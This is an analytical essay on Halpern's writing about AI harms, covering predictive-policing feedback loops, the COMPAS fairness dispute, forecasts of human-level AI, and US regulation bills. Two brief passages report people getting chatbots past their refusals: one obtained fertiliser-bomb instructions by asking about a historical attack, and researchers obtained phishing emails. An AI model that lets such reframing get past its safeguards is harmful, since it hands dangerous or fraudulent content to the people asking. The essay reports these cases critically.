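| Year | Cars in the North | Cars in the South | Offences recorded, North | Offences recorded, South |
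|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 20 |

By the third year the North appears to have four times as much crime as the South, although people in both districts behave identically. Whether the gap grows depends on the rule for moving cars. If the software divided the cars in proportion to recorded crime, it would keep six in the North and four in the South indefinitely. The gap would persist without widening, because each year's figures would seem to justify the previous year's patrols.

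The loop also needs data that depends on where the police are. People report burglaries whether or not a patrol car is nearby, so software trained on those reports is less vulnerable than software trained on drug arrests. Patrols may also deter some crime, which would lower the recorded figures. Halpern names no study that measured the effect in Los Angeles, so her account is best read as a plausible mechanism. Police departments can check for the loop by dividing offences by patrol cars. In the example, this gives ten per car in each district, which shows that the districts are the same.

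Gunshot sensors raise a similar problem. Inquest reports that the sensors send police mostly to poor neighbourhoods, because that is where they are installed, and that they often mistake fireworks or a backfiring car for gunfire. A city that judged neighbourhoods by these alerts would find gunfire only where it had put sensors. But a city without sensors would also miss gunfire. Chicago Booth cites research by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac that found the vast majority of gunshots go unreported.

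### Risk scores in Broward County

After an arrest, a judge may consult a risk score. In a footnote, Halpern cites a 2016 study by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, of more than seven thousand arrests in Broward County, Florida. She writes that it found the county's system "twice as likely to label Black defendants future criminals" as white ones.

The system was COMPAS, from a company then called Northpointe and now equivant, which scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, and counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Its published counts give these results:

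| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Scored as higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of reoffenders scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

The false positive rate, the share of people who were flagged among those who did not reoffend, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Halpern's wording instead describes the share of all defendants whom the score put at higher risk, which was 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. That share can differ between groups without any error. ProPublica's original story, *Machine Bias*, clearly refers to people whom the formula flagged wrongly.

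Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a given score meant the same for both groups. The table supports this fairly well, since 63% of the people flagged in one group and 59% in the other went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the company and ProPublica could both be right.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in one group reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in another do. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

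| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone the score flags | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged by mistake | 20 | 12 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

A flag means exactly the same thing in both groups. But the first group has more mistaken flags and fewer people who stay out of trouble, so each of those people is more than twice as likely to receive one. Chouldechova gives the general relation:

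FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate and p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score never flags anyone by mistake.

The gap in Broward County was wider than this arithmetic alone requires. The score missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white reoffenders, or 37% overall. If it had missed 37% of reoffenders in each group, with the other figures unchanged, the false positive rates would have been about 39% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

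The county could equalise the rates by requiring a higher score before it flagged a Black defendant. A flag would then indicate a greater risk for a Black defendant than for a white one, and the county would miss more Black reoffenders. A more accurate score would reduce the conflict, but COMPAS was not very accurate. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risks correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge has reason to care how often flagged people reoffend, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care how often people like him are flagged. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical idea, and we cannot use statistics to choose between these two concerns.

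Both sides also used arrests as a proxy for crime. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest more Black people for the same behaviour. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from policing, and the arrest records cannot show how much.

Halpern's footnote adds that the system assessed risk partly by asking whether a defendant's parent had ever gone to jail. That question is among the 137 on the questionnaire. But according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score uses only six inputs, and the great majority of the questions assess a person's needs. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment but refused to share the calculations, so defendants could not check what had counted against them.

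It is also uncertain how much the scores harmed people in Broward County, which used them to decide on release before trial, not for sentencing. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention, and the judge who oversaw most of the hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. ProPublica's clearest example of harm comes from Wisconsin, where Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal that recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, one of the score's creators testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

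Risk scores can also keep people out of prison. In 2014, Virginia judges using such scores sent nearly half of nonviolent offenders to alternatives to prison. Halpern worries that judges trust the scores too easily. She quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman on a Canadian study in which lawyers and judges did not think risk software was especially reliable, but liked it partly because it protected them from blame.

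Halpern blames the designers for most of these failures. The errors in her examples, including unequal errors between groups, are well documented, but they have different causes. Retraining reduced the mistakes about gender. Auditors can find bias in hiring software by examining each job separately, if they can get the data. Williams needed a rule about what counts as grounds for arrest. A city worried about feedback loops needs crime figures that do not depend on its patrols. In Broward County, no redesign could make an imperfect score equal in every respect while the two groups' arrest rates differed. Officials there had to decide how many people they were willing to keep in jail who would not have reoffended.

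## 2021 to 2026: present harms, future risks and the case for regulation

Halpern opens her 2021 essay in The New York Review of Books with a 2015 open letter in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others asked for research to keep increasingly capable AI safe. They wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". By 2021 the letter had over 8,000 signatures, and Halpern asks what the signers want. Most were academics, but they also included researchers at Palantir, a surveillance company that helped American immigration officers round up undocumented people, and the leaders of Vicarious, a robotics firm that boasted of cutting its clients' labour hours by more than half. It is fair to ask whose wishes an obedient machine would serve, though the list of signers doesn't show that the letter's worry was mistaken.

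Halpern in effect ranks the dangers of AI. She spends much of the essay on biased hiring, policing and sentencing, then turns to unemployment, a fear she calls "not misplaced", citing an Oxford Economics forecast that automation will eliminate 20 million jobs by 2030. She writes that the fear of AI reaching human-level intelligence and outwitting people "remains, thus far, the stuff of science fiction". She ends with the danger she does expect, that people will admire these systems so much that they hand over their curiosity, compassion and autonomy to "a narrow, algorithmically driven vision of what counts".

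Halpern states that harms happening now deserve attention, and the cases from Indiana to Detroit support this. She makes a separate claim that machines able to outthink people are not in prospect, although her phrase "thus far" allows that this could change. In 2021 she only hints at a third claim, that worry about such machines crowds out worry about present harms, when she remarks that the harms she has described are "not usually what people fear about artificial intelligence".

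### Larson's argument and GPT-3's essay

Halpern bases her scepticism about human-level AI on *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur. Larson argues that success on narrow tasks, with fast computers and plenty of data, is "picking low-hanging fruit" and brings general intelligence no closer. He says machine learning works by induction, or generalising from examples, while common sense also needs abduction, or guessing the best explanation for something unexpected. Someone who sees one wet car on a dry street guesses that its owner has just washed it, without having studied thousands of wet cars. Larson holds that nobody knows how to program such guesses and that more data will not produce them. Halpern finds this convincing, and adds that human intelligence draws on a lifetime of varied experience.

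Halpern herself asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, for an essay called "The Future of Humanity". The model produced a string of phrases that one might expect under that title, and she calls them "vacuous". She also writes that machines "can't jump domains". Aiva, a program that composes music, cannot drive a car, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go player, cannot play chess.

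This was weak evidence even in 2021. A bad essay shows only what one model could do at the time, and later models using the same method might do better. In 2017 Google's DeepMind had followed AlphaGo with AlphaZero, which used one learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each. Aiva and AlphaGo were narrow because their builders designed each for a single task. GPT-3 was a better test than either, and by Halpern's account it could write both stories and essays from a few prompts.

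The claim that machines cannot jump domains soon proved wrong. In *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023), Halpern herself reports that chatbots could write computer code, summarise legal and financial documents and pass the bar exam. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. Nobody could produce such proofs just by stringing together the phrases expected in them.

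Larson could still say that these systems do not understand things as people do, and a contest problem is much tidier than ordinary life. But a machine does not need a humanlike mind to outwit somebody. AlphaGo won without curiosity or a body. Halpern concludes that machines will not get the better of us because they know things differently, but that conclusion does not follow. These results remove her reason for leaving the question to novelists, though they do not show that people will lose control of AI, which also depends on how the systems use their abilities and who can stop them.

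Halpern's closing warning does not depend on Larson's argument, and may be stronger without it. It is much harder to refuse the judgment of a machine that is usually right than of one that writes vacuous essays, so better machines make the surrender she fears more likely.

### Does fear of the future crowd out the present?

Halpern came closest to saying so in May 2023, when she was also writing about AI for The New Yorker. *Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I.* (2023) describes a Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a new agency to license powerful models. The senators spent much of their time on who should serve on it and whether it could be international, which Halpern calls "a fascinating future exercise that ignored the present danger". The "future exercise" was designing a regulator, and the "present danger" was that chatbots would manipulate voters in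 the coming election. The quickest remedy, she writes, was for OpenAI to withdraw its models until they could no longer do this. She was complaining that Congress was slow, and said nothing against people who worry about extinction.

Other critics do make the full argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out as premises and a conclusion. They argue that talk of existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, and that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. The paper disputes each link. It argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and also explains the growth in existential worry, and that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with current harms. It concedes that talk of the future could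 distract if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down present harms.

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talk of distant dangers need not reduce people's "alertness to present problems".

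In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote as campaigners who want the public to press for regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively than warnings of extinction. If that is right, the present harms are unlikely to lose the public's attention.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because reading a few headlines in a survey is not much like years of news coverage, and the experiments measured worry, not what people did about it. Even if people can worry about both kinds of harm, Senate hearings and foundation money are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism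 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

Halpern cited some evidence for this institutional version, but to make a different point. In 2024 she quoted a Politico report about an organisation, backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices. She used it as an example of technology companies capturing their regulators. The organisation was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and the critics in Politico's report feared that its network's interest in long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules.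 Their fear is plausible, but Congress also failed to pass a general law on automated scoring in 2018, when few of its members were discussing the risk of human extinction from AI.

Many AI safety researchers reply that the two kinds of danger have the same cause: companies release systems that nobody has tested properly or can reliably control. Halpern's own reporting supports them. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, yet in *What We Still Don’t Know About How A.I. Is Trained* (2023) she describes getting GPT-4 to explain a fertiliser bomb by asking about a historical attack. Amazon's program marked down graduates of women's colleges, which its developers had not intended either. Testing before release could catch both failures, and it would matter more as models became more capable. Present systems may also contribute directly to larger dangers. *Current and Near-Term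 AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely. For example, AI-generated falsehoods could hamper the response to a pandemic.

Critics of the safety researchers answer that somebody has to choose what to test for. A laboratory that worries about biological weapons will look for those, and may never check how its model ranks résumés. The people whom the résumé software rejects have no say in what the laboratory tests. Some harms also involve no loss of control. Indiana's welfare system rejected incomplete applications because its operators had set that rule, and a face-recognition network that tracks immigrants perfectly is doing what its buyer wants. The shared-cause reply is right about Amazon and the chatbot, but it explains little about Indiana, where the problem was what the operators wanted. Halpern had raised the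 same question about the 2015 letter.

### Halpern's essays after ChatGPT

Halpern's first complaint about GPT-4 was OpenAI's secrecy. When she asked the model about her novel *Summer Hours at the Robbers Library*, it described Kit as a man who had just left prison. Kit is a woman who works as a librarian and has never been in prison. Halpern could easily spot mistakes about her own book, but OpenAI had declined to publish the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. She argues that this secrecy makes the dangers worse, since a model could absorb and spread many falsehoods without anyone outside the company being able to tell. O'Neil had made the same objection to opaque scoring models, and it applies equally to a model that might someday pose larger dangers.

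In *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, published in December 2023, she quotes another open letter, but her examples support only the concerns she already shared. In the letter, more than a thousand technologists had called for a six-month pause in work on the most advanced AI. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, replace humanity and perhaps take control of civilisation. "These were not theoretical concerns," she writes, which could suggest that she had changed her mind about the future. Yet her examples are malware, job losses and persuasive phishing emails, which IBM researchers needed five minutes to trick ChatGPT into writing. None of them is about losing control to a machine. In the same article she insists that chatbots do not understand what they produce, and calls them "stochastic parrots", a phrase she borrows from the linguist Emily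 Bender.

Her evidence on jobs needs correcting. She reports in 2023 that Goldman Sachs thought AI could soon replace 300 million full-time jobs, and in 2024 that this many "will be lost or degraded". The bank's economists had estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation, and they expected it to take over only part of the work in most occupations. In 2024 she also cites a count of actual losses by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which found that AI had eliminated nearly four thousand American jobs in May 2023. That count covers one country for one month and leaves out people whom firms never hired, so it cannot confirm or refute the bank's estimate.

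In "The Coming Tech Autocracy" (The New York Review of Books, November 2024), Halpern expands her list of present harms. It now includes the harm to workers in Kenya who watched killings and child abuse all day to filter them out of Facebook, and the water and electricity that large models consume. She also includes a medical algorithm that used past spending as a proxy for need and so directed more care to white patients than to Black ones. The essay does not discuss machines outwitting people, and Halpern neither repeats nor withdraws the line about science fiction.

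Her view of the future did change. In 2021 she expected people to give up their autonomy by choice, but in 2024 she expected technology companies to take it by gaining so much money and power that they decide what is best for everyone else. This is also a forecast, and it depends on AI being extremely lucrative. She cites an estimate that AI will add nearly $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Machines that struggle to write a coherent essay would hardly be worth that much, so her later fear is hard to reconcile with her earlier confidence in Larson.

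### The regulation she wants

Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said that governments should wait to regulate AI until they saw "meaningful harm". Halpern replies that the harms are "already evident". She reports that 98% of the deepfakes found online in 2023 were pornographic, that 99% of the people in those were women, and that most of these women had no legal remedy in American courts. She calls the European Union's AI Act the most comprehensive law on such harms, and cites a poll in which more than 70% of Americans favoured safety standards for AI.

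Halpern was wary of Altman's licensing plan in 2023. She thought it was not a bad idea on its face, but that requiring a licence to build powerful models would protect OpenAI, which had built its own without one, from newer competitors. By 2024 she was warmer towards a federal AI agency, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposes in *Taming Silicon Valley*. She called it "a fine idea" but thought a Republican president would never carry it out. She also expected judges to obstruct it, because the Supreme Court had just overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' reading of unclear laws.

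Her explanation of why Congress does so little had also become harsher by 2024. Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023) criticised the headline of her New Yorker article on the Senate for suggesting that lawmakers wanted to regulate but did not know how, when many of them owned shares in technology companies. Halpern did write mostly about lawmakers who were clumsy or slow to act in 2018 and 2023, but in 2024 she writes about lobbying and campaign money.

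The proposal Halpern finds "most intriguing" comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who wants to license AI engineers as states license doctors. Engineers would need an accredited education and a licence to do commercial work. Independent bodies would write codes of conduct and could suspend anyone who broke them, and people harmed by careless engineering could sue for malpractice. The plan seems to avoid Congress, and Halpern likes it because it bypasses the companies and needs no new government bureaucracy. But only a law can make a licence compulsory, and the companies could lobby against that law. Hundreds of engineers may also work on one model, which makes it harder to identify whose carelessness caused an injury than it is with a surgeon.

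Congress has since moved towards creating the agency. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Nearest idea in Halpern's essays |
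|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The agency, in a weaker form |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Altman's licensing plan, which she distrusted |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Marcus's call to make companies liable |

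Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, so a bill has a better chance than Halpern expected, but President Trump would still have to sign it. Her worry about entrenched companies applies most to Schiff's version, since a large company can afford a long approval process more easily than a new one. The bills also deal with the machines she once treated as science fiction. Allegheny County's risk score comes from a modest statistical model and the county's own records, so a regulator of frontier AI would probably never look at it.
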